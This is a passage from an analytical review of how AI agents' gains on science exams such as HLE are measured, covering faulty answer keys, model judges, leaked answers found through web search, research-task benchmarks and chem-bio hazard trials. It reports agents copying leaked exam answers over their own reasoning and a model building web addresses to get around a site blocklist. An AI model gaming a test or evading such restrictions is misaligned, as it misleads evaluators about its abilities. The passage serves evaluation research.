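A question with a wrong key usually adds nothing to a gain, because both the agent and the base model lose the mark. If w is the share of wrong keys and g is the gain on the questions with right ones,

measured gain = (1 − w) × g + w × (a − b)

where a is the share of wrong keys that the agent matches and b is the share that the base model matches. The table uses FutureHouse's 29% for w and a gain of 20 points for g. The matching rates are made up, but they are within or near the range in Zhai and colleagues' results, where models matched the original key on 8–20% of the revised questions.

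| Case | Agent matches | Base model matches | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither matches a wrong key | 0% | 0% | 14.2 |
| Search leads the agent to the right answer, and the base model shares the key's mistake | 5% | 20% | 9.9 |
| Search leads the agent to the key's mistake | 20% | 5% | 18.6 |

In the first case, the wrong keys reduce the measured gain by almost a third. With the organisers' figure of 18% instead of 29%, the measured gain would be 16.4 points. In the second case, the measured gain is halved because the agent loses marks for finding the right answer.

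The third case can also happen, as with a question about how soon a pharmacist must use a single-dose ampoule after opening it in a sterile environment. The official answer is one hour, but FutureHouse and an independent expert think the US standard applies that limit only to vials and requires ampoules to be used immediately. A slide from a pharmacy board meeting can give the impression that the limit applies to ampoules too. FutureHouse says research agents often find this slide and give the official answer, so they are marked correct for an answer it considers wrong.

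Wrong keys also lower the highest score that a model can reach by answering correctly. If the organisers' 15.4% is the share of wrong keys across the whole exam, that ceiling is 84.6%. Tools recovered 18% of the questions that Grok 4 had missed, and the same share for Claude Mythos Preview, if every missed question counts as one the model could have got right. With the lower ceiling, the figures become 22% for Grok 4 and 28% for Mythos Preview, so tools may be helping the newer model more. Kimi K3.1 Pro's 70.0% with tools would already be within 15 points of the ceiling. The organisers plan to move researchers to a regularly updated version, HLE-Rolling, as scores approach this limit.

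### The making of HLE Bio/Chem Gold

After the audit, FutureHouse released HLE Bio/Chem Gold, a smaller set of questions that human experts and its own AI research tools had validated. Wrong keys should distort measured gains much less on this set than on the original questions. A workflow that gains 20 points on the Gold set could gain only 14 to 16 on HLE's unchecked biology and chemistry questions, even if it helps equally with both.

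But the selection may also favour agents that search. FutureHouse's tools look for evidence in published papers, so another agent with access to papers has a good chance of finding any answer they can confirm. Questions based on unpublished experiments would tend to drop out, because neither the tools nor most outside experts could confirm the answers. Results on the Gold set might therefore overstate how much retrieval helps with difficult biology and chemistry in general.

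The existing results don't settle whether this happened. In Eigen-1's ablations, letting the agents search a collection of papers added 16 points on the Gold set, which fits the idea. But DeepSeek-V3.1 did no better on these questions when it could browse the web by itself, and web search recovered only 11% of the questions Tongyi DeepResearch had missed, compared with the 15–18% that tools recovered for leading models on the whole of HLE. Those comparisons involve different models and tools, so they are weak evidence against a bias.

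A better test would run one agent, with and without retrieval, on both HLE Bio/Chem Gold and biology and chemistry questions from outside it that Zhai and colleagues had verified or corrected. If retrieval raised the agent's score much more on the Gold set, how its questions were selected would be a likely cause. Zhai and colleagues' experts also needed evidence for each answer, so their set could have a milder form of the same bias.

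### How a model judge marks an answer

Tang and colleagues marked Eigen-1's answers with o3-mini, the same model judge that the HLE organisers use. The judge receives the question, the system's full response and the official answer. It picks out the final answer, explains whether it differs meaningfully from the official one, and returns yes or no. Its instructions allow a small margin of error for numbers and require it to reject ambiguous or non-equivalent answers.

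The instructions also forbid the judge to solve the problem or argue for a different answer. This keeps the marking consistent but prevents the judge from correcting the key. If the original key puts the oculomotor damage in the reticular formation, a judge that follows its instructions will mark "midbrain" as wrong.

Even with a perfect key, a judge can accept a wrong answer or reject a right one. The judge's instructions don't define what counts as a small margin for numbers. On the PHREEQC geochemistry exam, a pH of 2.751 was right and 2.750 was wrong, but a judge marking them as free-text answers might well accept both. Molecules are another likely source of errors. A system may give a correct structure as a SMILES string when the key has a chemical name, or use another valid name. The judge then has to convert between them, which many language models do badly.

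Errors of this kind could also have affected which questions are in the exam. According to the preprint, GPT-4o marked the models' attempts when contributors submitted their questions. If GPT-4o rejected a correct answer because of its form, the question would have counted as one that the model being tested couldn't answer.

If the judge makes the same kinds of error at the same rate for both systems, they reduce the gain:

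measured gain = true gain × (1 − share of wrong answers accepted − share of right answers rejected)

Suppose the judge accepts 5% of wrong answers and never rejects a right one. A base model with a true score of 13% would score 4.4 points too high, and an agent with a true score of 48% would score 2.6 points too high. The measured gain would be about 33 points instead of 35. For a gain as large as Eigen-1's, wrong answer keys could be a much bigger problem than these marking errors.

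The errors are more serious if they favour one system. An agent's final answer may be easier to read because its last step tidied it up, or harder to read because it lists several possibilities. Its longer explanation might also influence the judge, which sees the whole response. EvaluatorGPT preferred GPT-4's answers, which were fluent but wrong, to ChemCrow's, but it had no answer key, so its failure is a poor guide to how often o3-mini makes mistakes. A closer comparison is WebArena, a test of web browsing. Researchers who examined agent benchmarks in 2025 found that it used a model judge without validating it and overestimated performance by 1.4–5.2%. An error of that size could explain a gain of a few points, but not one of 35.

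The most direct way to check an automatic judge is to have experts mark some of the same answers without seeing its decisions. An appendix to *Eigen-Agent* describes a planned check of 20 items by two blinded experts. A sample that small can detect a judge that is often wrong, but not one that is occasionally wrong. Even if the experts agreed with the judge on all 20 items, its error rate could be as high as 14%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 2%, they would have to check about 149 answers, the size of the whole Gold set, and find no errors.

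Other checks take less expert time. In their first round, Zhai and colleagues let the judge answer "uncertain" as well as "correct" or "incorrect", which picks out borderline cases for a person to examine. They treated its verdicts as a reason to recheck a question, not as proof that the key was right or wrong. When they repaired faulty questions, models' average stated confidence rose by about 2 to 11 points, depending on the model, so unusually low confidence may also point to a badly written question.

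To verify an agent's gain over its base model, experts can start with the questions that the judge marked differently for the two, since the others don't affect the difference in scores. Eigen-1 got 72 of the 149 Gold questions right and DeepSeek got 20, so their marks differed on between 52 and 92 questions. Experts could mark both systems' answers to all of these, then check a sample of the rest for cases where the judge wrongly gave both systems the same mark.

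## Web search that finds the test itself

An agent that can search the web may find the exam's answer key, including any errors in it. Researchers share exams on Hugging Face, a site for datasets and models, and on the code-sharing site GitHub. Hugging Face restricts access to the official copies of HLE and GPQA, but anyone with access can upload an open copy. Questions also appear on exam-preparation websites, in online forums and in papers that print them as examples. An agent can find these pages without looking for the exam, because a search that uses the wording of the question, as ChemToolAgent's did, is likely to return a page with the same wording.

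Wang and colleagues describe a case in which Tongyi DeepResearch found a medical question on the homework site Chegg. It dropped its own line of reasoning and gave the answer on the page. They distinguish three degrees of contamination:

- **Benchmark pages.** The search results include an address that points to an exam or a question bank. The agent may never open the page.
- **Question or source.** The agent opens a page that contains the wording of the question, or the article behind it, but not the official answer.
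- **Question and answer.** The page has both, so the agent can copy.

If an exam question comes from a published paper, it is hard to say whether finding that paper through web search counts as cheating or legitimate research, because a chemist with the same question would also want to find it.

### Open copies on Hugging Face

Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) made the first measurements in *Search-Time Data Contamination*. They work at Scale AI, one of the organisations behind HLE. In May and June 2025 they gave HLE, GPQA and SimpleQA (a test of short factual questions) to three agents from the search company Perplexity and recorded every source the agents retrieved. They counted an answer as contaminated if its sources included a Hugging Face copy of the exam.

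| Exam | Contaminated answers | Accuracy on these, compared with the rest | Effect of all web search on Sonar Deep Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE | 3.4% | Over 10 points higher (Sonar Pro), 20 points higher (Deep Research) | Score roughly triples |
| SimpleQA | 1.0–1.2% | About 7 points higher (Sonar Pro and Reasoning Pro), 1.3 points higher (Deep Research) | Score more than doubles |
| GPQA | 1.9–4.2% | No higher, sometimes lower | Almost none |

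Han and colleagues summarise the rate as about 3% of questions, which fits HLE but is too high for SimpleQA. In one HLE run, Sonar Deep Research worked out an answer, found a different one in an open copy of the exam, and submitted that instead.

The higher accuracy could have another cause, since the contaminated questions may just have been easier. To check, Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and ran the same questions again. Accuracy fell by "approximately 15%". They don't say whether this means per cent or percentage points, but they label the result an "accuracy difference" and use the per cent sign for other gaps between two scores, so they probably mean points. The effect on a whole exam is

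inflation = share of questions leaked × (accuracy with the leak − accuracy on the same questions without it)

On HLE, a drop of 15 percentage points on the 3.4% of questions that leaked would lower the score on the whole exam by about 0.5 points. If the drop is 15 per cent of the agent's accuracy instead, the effect is smaller. An agent that got 40% of the leaked questions right would drop to 34%, and its score on the whole exam would fall by about 0.2 points.

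The true rate of contamination could be higher, because the program that searched for copies only looked for web addresses containing "huggingface" and the name of the exam, so it would miss copies on other sites. It could also flag an address by mistake, because it searched for HLE as the letters "hle", which also occur in "athlete".

A further experiment limited the search to pages from before each exam's release. Scores on HLE and SimpleQA fell, most visibly for Sonar Deep Research on HLE, but stayed well above the scores without search. Later pages therefore helped, and some may have been copies or discussions of the exam, but most of the benefit of search seems to have come from earlier pages. The date filter relies on information that some pages lack, so a few later pages could have got through.

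The rates also depend on the search tool. Han and colleagues found that agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, perhaps because their tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews.

### Leaked answers on six exams

Wang and colleagues looked for contamination beyond Hugging Face when they ran Tongyi DeepResearch on HLE Bio/Chem Gold and the medical exams. They used a different method to detect each degree of contamination. A program identified benchmark pages by comparing the addresses in the search results with a list of patterns. It detected question text by measuring the longest passage that a page shared with the question. A model judge (DeepSeek V4 Pro) checked what the agent had retrieved for leaked answers. It could report a leak only if the page contained long stretches of the original question word for word, together with the official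 answer, so a similar case with a patient of a different age did not count.

People then checked some of the judge's decisions. On MedQA, about 95% of the leaks it reported were real. On the first 160 questions of Medbullets, all the leaks it reported were real, and it found 83% of the leaks that people found. The 83% figure is based on at most 12 leaks, and Wang and colleagues didn't measure this share for the other exams.

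The table shows the percentage of questions at each degree. The first column includes the questions in the other two.

| Exam | Benchmark pages in the results | Question found, no answer | Question and answer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE Bio/Chem Gold | 48.3 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| MedXpertQA | 40.6 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Medbullets | 31.9 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| MedMCQA | 74.5 | 5.5 | 24.3 |
| MedQA | 31.5 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
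| MMLU, medical subjects | 29.8 | 1.1 | 7.7 |

On HLE Bio/Chem Gold, the agent's searches returned benchmark pages for 72 of the 149 questions, but it found leaked answers to only three. The first column is a poor guide to leakage because its patterns match any page on GitHub and any address containing a word such as "test" or "question". MedMCQA, a 2022 benchmark drawn from Indian medical entrance exams, had by far the most leaked answers. Exam-preparation sites have had years to copy its questions.

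Finding a leaked answer does not always raise an agent's score. Gemini Deep Research opened pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but it scored 99% with search and 97% without, so the leaks can have added very little to its score. Leaked pages may also list the options in a different order from the exam. Tongyi DeepResearch sometimes took the wrong option from such a page, then corrected itself a step or two later.

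A specialised search engine can return no leaked answers for one exam but many for another. Valyu Deep Research, which seems to draw on curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, found none for MedQA. For PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed abstracts, it found leaked answers to 65 of 100 questions, though the paper also gives the rate as 78%.

### The estimate of 4%

Wang and colleagues report that contamination can inflate scores by up to 4%. The figure appears to come from HLE Bio/Chem Gold, where the agent scored 24.8% on the whole exam and 20.8% on the 77 questions without benchmark pages. The comparison assumes that those 77 questions are a fair sample of the exam. Wang and colleagues state this assumption, but there are good reasons to doubt it. An agent searches for longer when a question is hard, so it has more chances to find a benchmark page. Questions on well-documented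 topics may be easier to answer and also have more copies online.

The comparison can be misleading, as the other exams show. On MedMCQA, where nearly a quarter of the answers leaked, the agent scored 87.3% overall and 90.2% on the questions without benchmark pages. The same subtraction would imply that contamination lowered its score by 2.9 points, but the questions with benchmark pages were probably harder.

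On HLE Bio/Chem Gold, a four-point difference is about six questions. The agent correctly answered all three questions whose answers had leaked and missed the three for which it had found only the question. The rest of the difference must come from the 66 questions where the search turned up a suspicious web address but no leaked question or answer. The agent answered 27% of those correctly, compared with 21% of the clean questions, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

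### Running the same questions with the leaks blocked

A better test keeps the questions the same and removes the leak, as Han and colleagues did by blocking Hugging Face. In the most recent test of this kind, *Glasseek*, Pang, Su and colleagues (2026) ran five open agents on BrowseComp with and without safeguards that blocked benchmark sites and kept the agents away from answer files on the test computer. BrowseComp's questions are about obscure facts of all kinds, so the results may not carry over to science exams.

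| Agent | Runs with a leak (%) | Accuracy on these runs | With leaks blocked | Fall in overall score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents-A1 | 11.2 | 91.6 | 46.5 | 5.1 |
| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 9.3 | 89.1 | 62.2 | 2.7 |
| BigBang-V1 | 4.8 | 86.9 | 75.4 | 0.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.1 | 77.8 | 51.9 | 0.5 |
| Apodex-mini | 3.3 | 81.0 | 76.2 | 0.1 |

Apodex-mini had more leaks than DeepSeek-V4-Flash but gained less from them, because it could answer most of the leaked questions anyway. Leaks accounted for about half of Agents-A1's correct answers on the affected questions. Pang and colleagues were comparing these agents with one of their own, which gave them a reason to look hard for leaks in the others. The safeguards may have blocked some legitimately useful pages, such as software documentation on GitHub.

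Anthropic did something similar on a smaller scale for Claude Opus 4.6. An improved detector flagged 11 BrowseComp answers from a multi-agent version of the model. With the leaks blocked, the multi-agent version still got eight of the 11 right, and its BrowseComp score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

### Answers the agent already knew

An agent can also do well on a search test without finding much. *LiveBrowseComp* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models on four exams without tools. MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of the BrowseComp questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. Such a model may use search mainly to confirm an answer it could already guess.

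They ran the same test on HLE, again with four attempts, and Seed 2.0 scored 50.2% without tools. Tools added 8.0 points to its score, 9.0 to Kimi K2.6's and 5.8 to MiniMax M2.5's. Seed 2.0's gain equals 16% of the questions it had missed without tools, a share similar to those of the leading models in developers' own HLE reports.

BrowseComp is meant to measure search, so answering from memory is a problem there. HLE's organisers wanted to test models' knowledge and reasoning, so a high HLE score without tools is legitimate unless the model saw the questions in training, but the test results don't show whether it did.

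Fan and colleagues took BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed collection of documents, and removed every document that supported a correct answer, leaving the irrelevant and misleading ones. The average score of six models fell from 26.1% without search to 6.2% when they could search the remaining documents. MiniMax M2.5's score fell from 44.5% to 8.0%. They conclude that the models rely on search to confirm their guesses and abandon correct ones when they find no confirmation.

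Different instructions may explain part of the 20-point fall. The prompt without tools instructed models to commit to an answer and guess when uncertain. The search prompt instructed them to investigate rigorously and answer once they had enough information, which gave them less reason to offer a guess they couldn't support. Running both conditions with the same prompt would show how much of the fall comes from the documents. Fan and colleagues did not try this with HLE, so the result is weak evidence of how an agent would handle a chemistry question when its search finds nothing useful.

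LiveBrowseComp has 335 questions that each depend on a fact from the 90 days before the exam was built, on topics such as films, sports, earthquakes and software flaws. Without search, every model scored below 2%. With search, 11 models scored from 28.0% to 43.2%, each at least 13 points below its BrowseComp score. People solved about 30% of the questions on each exam, so the new questions don't seem harder to research.

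### Remedies

The most common remedy is to block websites known to carry the exam. Anthropic's list for HLE, published with the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, includes news articles, blogs, web archives, a translation service that can display other sites' pages, GitHub's search page and the project page for X-Master, the agent inside SciMaster. Someone has to find each site before it can be blocked, and new copies can appear at any time. A model could also get around the list if it can construct its own web addresses. Anthropic found in internal tests that a model could use such addresses to run code through outside services, so it lets its agent open only links that have already appeared in the conversation.

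Because a list will miss some pages, Anthropic also has another model, Claude Opus 5, read every transcript. An answer is marked wrong if the agent is confirmed to have taken it from a page about HLE. This is stricter than rerunning the question. Under the same rule, Opus 4.6 would have lost credit for all 11 of its flagged BrowseComp answers, although it could answer eight of those questions without the leak.

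A fixed document collection gives every agent the same sources and lets researchers inspect them for leaks. Wang and colleagues recommend this kind of closed environment. But the score then depends on who chose the documents, and searching is easier than on the open web if the collection reliably contains the answer. A fixed collection also doesn't prevent a model from using answers it learned in training.

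Private questions prevent most copying, as long as the organisers control who sees them. But an agent still sends pieces of each question to a search engine, and outsiders can't check the answer key. FutureHouse could audit HLE's chemistry and biology answers because the questions were public. With a private exam, users would have to trust the organisers to find errors in the answer key.

New questions work only for a while. Fan and colleagues built LiveBrowseComp by May 2026, and Claude Fable 5.1's training data runs to June, so that data may already include some of the facts the exam tests. The team has also posted the exam on Hugging Face.

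Some exams include a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that lets developers find the exam in their training data and remove it. Han and colleagues found copies of HLE and GPQA with the string removed. Even an intact string helps a search agent's developers only if their search tool filters out pages that contain it.

Published search logs let other researchers check for leaks that the developers missed, but they can also leak the test, because they contain the questions and often the answers. Pang and colleagues found that some agents had opened earlier agents' records of solving the same question. Han and colleagues warn about this risk but published their complete logs on Hugging Face. Releasing logs only to researchers who agree not to repost them would reduce the risk, though open copies of HLE also came from restricted files.

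### How much of a search gain leaks can explain

Wang and colleagues' counts allow a rough estimate of how many correct answers on each exam were due to the leak. The estimate assumes that, without the leak, Tongyi DeepResearch would have answered the questions with leaked answers as accurately as it answered the whole exam without search. It attributes any additional correct answers on those questions to the leak.

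| Exam | Gain from search (points) | Part due to leaked answers (points) | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE Bio/Chem Gold | 9.4 | 1.7 | 18% |
| MedXpertQA | 12.2 | 0.4 | 4% |
| Medbullets | 3.0 | 0.5 | 16% |
| MedMCQA | 14.9 | 5.4 | 37% |
| MedQA | 2.3 | 0.2 | 9% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 2.9 | 0.4 | 15% |

Leaks can therefore explain a large part of the gain on an old and widely copied exam such as MedMCQA. On other exams, they can usually explain less than a fifth of it. These estimates are uncertain because the leaked questions may be harder or easier than average. If the agent would have missed every leaked question without the leak, leaks could explain the entire gain on MedMCQA, MMLU and MedQA, and most of it on Medbullets.

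On HLE Bio/Chem Gold, the three leaked answers could explain at most 2.0 points of the 9.4-point gain. Explaining the whole gain would take at least 14 leaked answers, so the detector would have had to miss at least 11. That seems unlikely if the detector works nearly as well on HLE as it did on Medbullets, but it could have missed a page that reworded the question.

Results from other agents also suggest that most of the gain on HLE is real. Blocking Hugging Face lowered the scores of Perplexity's agents by about half a point, while search as a whole roughly tripled one agent's score. Claude Mythos Preview still gained 7.9 points from tools when Anthropic blocked known HLE pages and reviewed every transcript. Some of those points may have come from running code instead of searching.

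## From exam scores to research work and hazard assessment

An agent's gain on a science exam comes from questions that an examiner chose, worded and cleared of irrelevant detail. This is true even if the gain is real, with a correct answer key, equal effort on both sides of the comparison and no leaked answers. Someone doing research or trying to do harm also has to choose and frame the questions, work out which details matter, and then carry out the work.

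### What an exam question leaves out

Exam questions have answers, so they don't test whether an agent can recognize an unsolvable problem. Agents are bad at this. Seven of the tasks in Crucible, the chemistry benchmark from Liu and colleagues, require a molecule that cannot exist, and the correct response is to submit nothing. The agents proposed a molecule in 90 of 98 attempts at these tasks, sometimes after concluding that a requirement "cannot be satisfied".

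Exam questions also use clean data. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine tasks that use raw experimental data. Earlier tests tend to use charts and images that researchers selected for papers, whereas a working laboratory also produces failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations.

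A failed step in research work can be hard to notice. A quantum-chemistry calculation with the wrong spin state may finish normally and return a plausible energy. The output is also different, because an exam answer is a letter, a number or a short phrase, while a laboratory robot needs a protocol that specifies the containers, volumes and pipetting steps.

Someone also has to do the physical work. In the AutoDNA laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, AI agents plan molecular biology experiments and run the instruments. But people built the laboratory, prepared the reagents, restocked supplies and dealt with some equipment failures (Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*).

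### Chemistry from design to analysis

Crucible's 1,078 tasks cover the four stages of a chemistry project: designing a molecule, making it, testing it and analysing the results. Liu and colleagues adapted the tasks from 18 published datasets and gave the agents 75 chemistry tools. Each model ran in a ReAct loop with a limit of 10 to 100 tool calls. Programs rather than a language model marked the submissions. The table shows scores out of 1 for eight of the 12 kinds of task.

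| Stage | Task | GLM-5.3, best overall | Best of 14 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Design a molecule to a specification | 0.607 | 0.632 |
| Make | Plan a synthesis route | 0.200 | 0.310 |
| Make | Predict a reaction's yield | 0.180 | 0.260 |
| Make | Turn a written procedure into a protocol | 0.702 | 0.715 |
| Make | Find the best reaction conditions | 0.333 | 0.464 |
| Test | Calculate an energy | 0.629 | 0.814 |
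| Analyse | Identify a molecule from its spectra | 0.573 | 0.587 |
| Analyse | Interpret instrument data | 0.700 | 0.700 |

Nobody made anything in a real laboratory. The agents could check their protocols on a robot simulator, and for reaction conditions the program returned yields that chemists had already measured and published. The score for that task is

score = (y − r) / (m − r)

where y is the best yield the agent found, r is the yield that the same number of randomly chosen experiments would be expected to find, and m is the highest yield available. If random choice would reach 70% and the maximum is 95%, an agent that finds 80% scores 0.4.

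Ling-3.0-Flash had the highest score on this task but ranked twelfth overall. On one family of reactions, the three best models overall began with two well-known ligands (molecules that attach to the metal catalyst) and rarely tried triphenylphosphine, which gave the highest average yield in most of the tasks. Their knowledge of chemistry may have hurt their results here, though it would have helped them answer an exam question about the usual choice of ligand.

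The agents also ignored their own checks. On one structure problem, a tool showed that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next's preferred molecule had the wrong formula, but the agent still ranked it first and put a candidate with the right formula second.

Grading the work product doesn't remove the problem of faulty answer keys. A synthesis route earns credit only if it matches the one in the patent, although chemists can often make a molecule in several ways. The two DeepSeek models lost more credit for routes that differed from the patent than for unusable ones, so their low scores for synthesis planning probably understate what they can do. The test also leaves out the leading closed models, such as Claude and GPT-6.

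### Genomics with messy data

Li and Ho (2026), in *GeneBench-Pro*, tested agents on 129 problems in genomics and related fields. Each problem gives the agent a short question and some imperfect data files, and leaves it to choose the method. One asks for the risk that a pregnancy will be affected by a recessive disease after one parent has tested negative as a carrier. A child can inherit the disease only if both parents are carriers, and then the chance is one in four, so

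risk = P(tested parent is a carrier anyway) × P(partner is a carrier) × 1/4

That would be an easy exam question if it supplied the two probabilities, but here the agent has to estimate them from five tables. It has to work out how often the test misses carriers of each type, reject signals from a lookalike stretch of DNA, and average over all potential partners instead of only those with test results. The correct risk is 0.00277.

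Li and Ho, who work at OpenAI, simulated the data so that each problem would have one defensible answer, and outside experts reviewed 82 of the problems. An attempt passes only if every required answer is right. At their best settings, GPT-5.5 passed 12.0% of attempts, Claude Opus 4.8 16.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 28.7%. GPT-5.6 Sol Pro reached 31.5%. These results are from June 2026, and stronger models have come out since. Li and Ho also made the problems harder after watching leading models attempt them, so the low scores are partly a result of the design, as with HLE.

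Agents reportedly sometimes notice a flaw in the data but don't act on it. In one problem, the agent has to estimate how a gene affects the amount of a protein, using measurements of six of the protein's fragments. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both found and removed four bad calibration runs. GPT-5.5 then averaged all six fragments, while Sol noticed that two of them responded to the gene differently from the rest and left them out.

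The problems have a median of six decisions at which a plausible mistake changes the answer. If an agent made each decision correctly with the same independent probability p, it would pass a typical problem with probability

p⁶

A pass rate of 12.0% corresponds to a p of 70%, and 28.7% to a p of 81%. A modest improvement at each decision can therefore more than double the share of completed analyses. The real decisions aren't equally hard, since Sol never solved 46% of the problems, but the calculation shows how an exam of single-step questions could understate progress on long tasks.

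The results fit a wider pattern described in *AI for Biologists*, a review of AI models and agents in biology by Cai, Kleist and colleagues (2026). They write that agents' recognised successes have been in conventional bioinformatics and statistics, while independent tests show that agents are brittle on realistic analyses.

### One agent with three levels of guidance

Lee and Rondinelli (2026), in *Can Autonomous LLM Agents Execute Multireference Quantum Chemistry Calculations?*, kept the model and chemistry software the same and varied the guidance. Their agent, running on Claude Opus 5, had to calculate 558 excitation energies for 84 molecules. The hardest part is choosing the "active space", the set of electrons and orbitals that the calculation treats in full detail. The calculation misses important effects if this set is too small, and the computer can't finish if it is too large.

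| Guidance | Energies matched to the reference states | Share of 558 | Average error (eV) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software manual and a database of earlier work | 139 | 24.9% | 0.373 |
| The same, with a troubleshooting guide | 246 | 44.1% | 0.339 |
| Full details of the reference calculations | 378 | 67.7% | 0.023 |

The troubleshooting guide, written with expert advice, lists what to do when a calculation crashes, settles on the wrong state or leaves out important orbitals. It raised the number of matched energies by 77%. Lee and Rondinelli also report that it reduced the average error, but the two averages cover different sets of energies. On the 109 energies that the agent matched both times, the error was slightly larger with the guide (0.268 eV) than without it (0.242 eV). The guide evidently helped the agent find more of the right states without making the calculated energies more accurate.

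The agent also completed 576 calculations with the guide and only 131 without it, so some of the improvement may come from trying more often. Extra attempts probably don't explain all of it, because the guide contains a specific procedure for finding states with unusually spread-out orbitals, and the share of those states that the agent matched rose from 4.8% to 46.0%.

When the agent had full details of the reference calculations, it was repeating published work, which is a different skill from planning it. It still missed about a third of the energies, mostly because it reached a limit of eight attempts.

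All three tests used the same model, Claude Opus 5, so its exam score could not have predicted the difference the guide made. A laboratory choosing an agent might therefore learn more from trying agents with the laboratory's own written procedures than from comparing exam scores.

### Do exam gains carry over to research?

ChemToolAgent provides the most direct evidence, because Yu and colleagues tested the same agent on exams and on practical tasks. With GPT-4o, its tools lowered the GPQA chemistry score by 6.7 points but raised the score for predicting reaction products by 66 points. Anyone judging the tools by the exam alone would have rejected them. However, the practical tasks were short and had known answers, and the base models are old.

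Scores for whole models show a looser connection between exams and research work. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 have the same published score on GPQA Diamond, but Opus did somewhat better on GeneBench-Pro, a research test. Opus also did better on HLE with tools, a harder exam than GPQA Diamond, so HLE and GeneBench-Pro rank the two models in the same order. Two models are too few to establish that this is typical.

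Ríos-García and colleagues collected more systematic evidence in Corral's simulated research environments, where ability on short reasoning questions best predicted an agent's success. But they wrote those questions for the same eight domains as the research tasks, whereas GPQA and HLE are much broader. Their result also concerns differences between models, so it doesn't show that a workflow that adds 10 points to an exam score will improve research performance.

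Exams are especially likely to understate the value of tools when the answer depends on doing something. In Crucible's test of reaction conditions, an agent that reports conditions it never tried scores zero, however good its reasoning. GeneBench-Pro's answers depend on data files too large to analyse without tools. An exam can include such problems, as PHREEQC-MCQ-200 does with its geochemistry simulations, but most exam writers avoid questions that require special software.

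### Question sets in hazard assessment

Most leading AI developers include tests for chemical and biological misuse in the reports they publish on new models. These reports help outsiders review the tests, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which compares the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the STREAM reporting framework.

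The question sets include LAB-Bench, which covers practical biology research, and the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems in virology experiments. Developers can compare a model's score with experts' scores. In early 2025, o3 did better than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026). Government institutes also support this testing. The UK's AI Safety Institute developed Inspect, software that gives models question sets and marks the answers.

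If a model can't answer questions that any competent virologist can, a developer has some reason to think it would be a poor guide for a novice. Once the model beats the experts, the developer can no longer make that argument and needs other evidence or stronger safeguards. The high score doesn't by itself show that a novice could carry out the work with the model's help.

Under OpenAI's rules, two systems with very different exam scores can have the same biology rating. OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology and chemistry if the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. ChatGPT agent, a tool-using product released in July 2025, was the first to get this rating (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI said in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the agent crossed the threshold and was rating it High as a precaution. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is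 also rated High, according to Notebookcheck. OpenAI (2026) rates it "Critical", the next level up, only in cybersecurity.

Testing a model only without tools can understate what a determined user could do with it. In Crucible, tools helped some models much more than others. Scores without tools were still informative, as their correlation with scores with tools was about 0.8. But Gemma-4-26B, which had the lowest score without tools (0.129), scored 0.404 with them, above GPT-oss-120b's 0.389. An evaluator who tested the models without tools and examined only the strongest more closely could have overlooked Gemma-4-26B.

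Safeguards can also lower a model's score without lowering its capability. In one virology test, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave a model zero whenever it refused to answer. Such a score measures the model with its safeguards working, so someone who gets around them, or uses a model without them, could get more help than the score suggests.

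### Trials of people with and without AI help

The most relevant evidence about hazard comes from studies that give people a task and measure whether AI helps them do it. Two studies published in February 2026 did this with novices and 2025 models. Zhang and colleagues tested them on biology questions and computer tasks, while *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues) tested them in a laboratory.

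| | Questions and computer tasks | Laboratory work |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 57 | 153 |
| Time allowed | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks | 39 sessions of four hours |
| Success with internet only | About 5% | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Success with AI as well | Over 17% | 5.2% (4 of 77) |
| Main result (95% interval) | Odds ratio 4.16 (2.63–6.87) | Risk ratio 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

A risk ratio divides one success rate by another, while an odds ratio first converts each rate p into odds, p / (1 − p). The 4.16 reported by Zhang and colleagues is an odds ratio, though they describe it as 4.16 times the accuracy. Accuracy rose about 3.4-fold, which is still a large effect.

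On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with the internet and AI, while experts without AI scored 22.2%. AI made no clear difference on a longer virology design task, where people scored 58.2% without it and 53.4% with it. Zhang and colleagues think this is because they gave everyone the key paper, so nobody had to find it. The results for written questions come from only ten people, a small sample of the novices who might use these models. Each person alternated between working with and without AI.

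Novices with AI often did worse than the AI alone. On LAB-Bench, they scored 42.2%, while a model by itself scored 60.5%. The main exception was HLE, where the novices scored 27.8% and the best model scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the back-and-forth between person and model. But the novices could also search the web, and a few found HLE questions posted online. Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting HLE data early for this reason, though the result is still weak evidence that people improve on the model's performance.

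### A laboratory trial with few successes

Hong and colleagues randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet with leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Participants worked on five tasks that together represent the main skills needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. They got safety training and four hours of training in using AI, but no instructions for the experiments. The models' safety classifiers were off. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know who had used AI.

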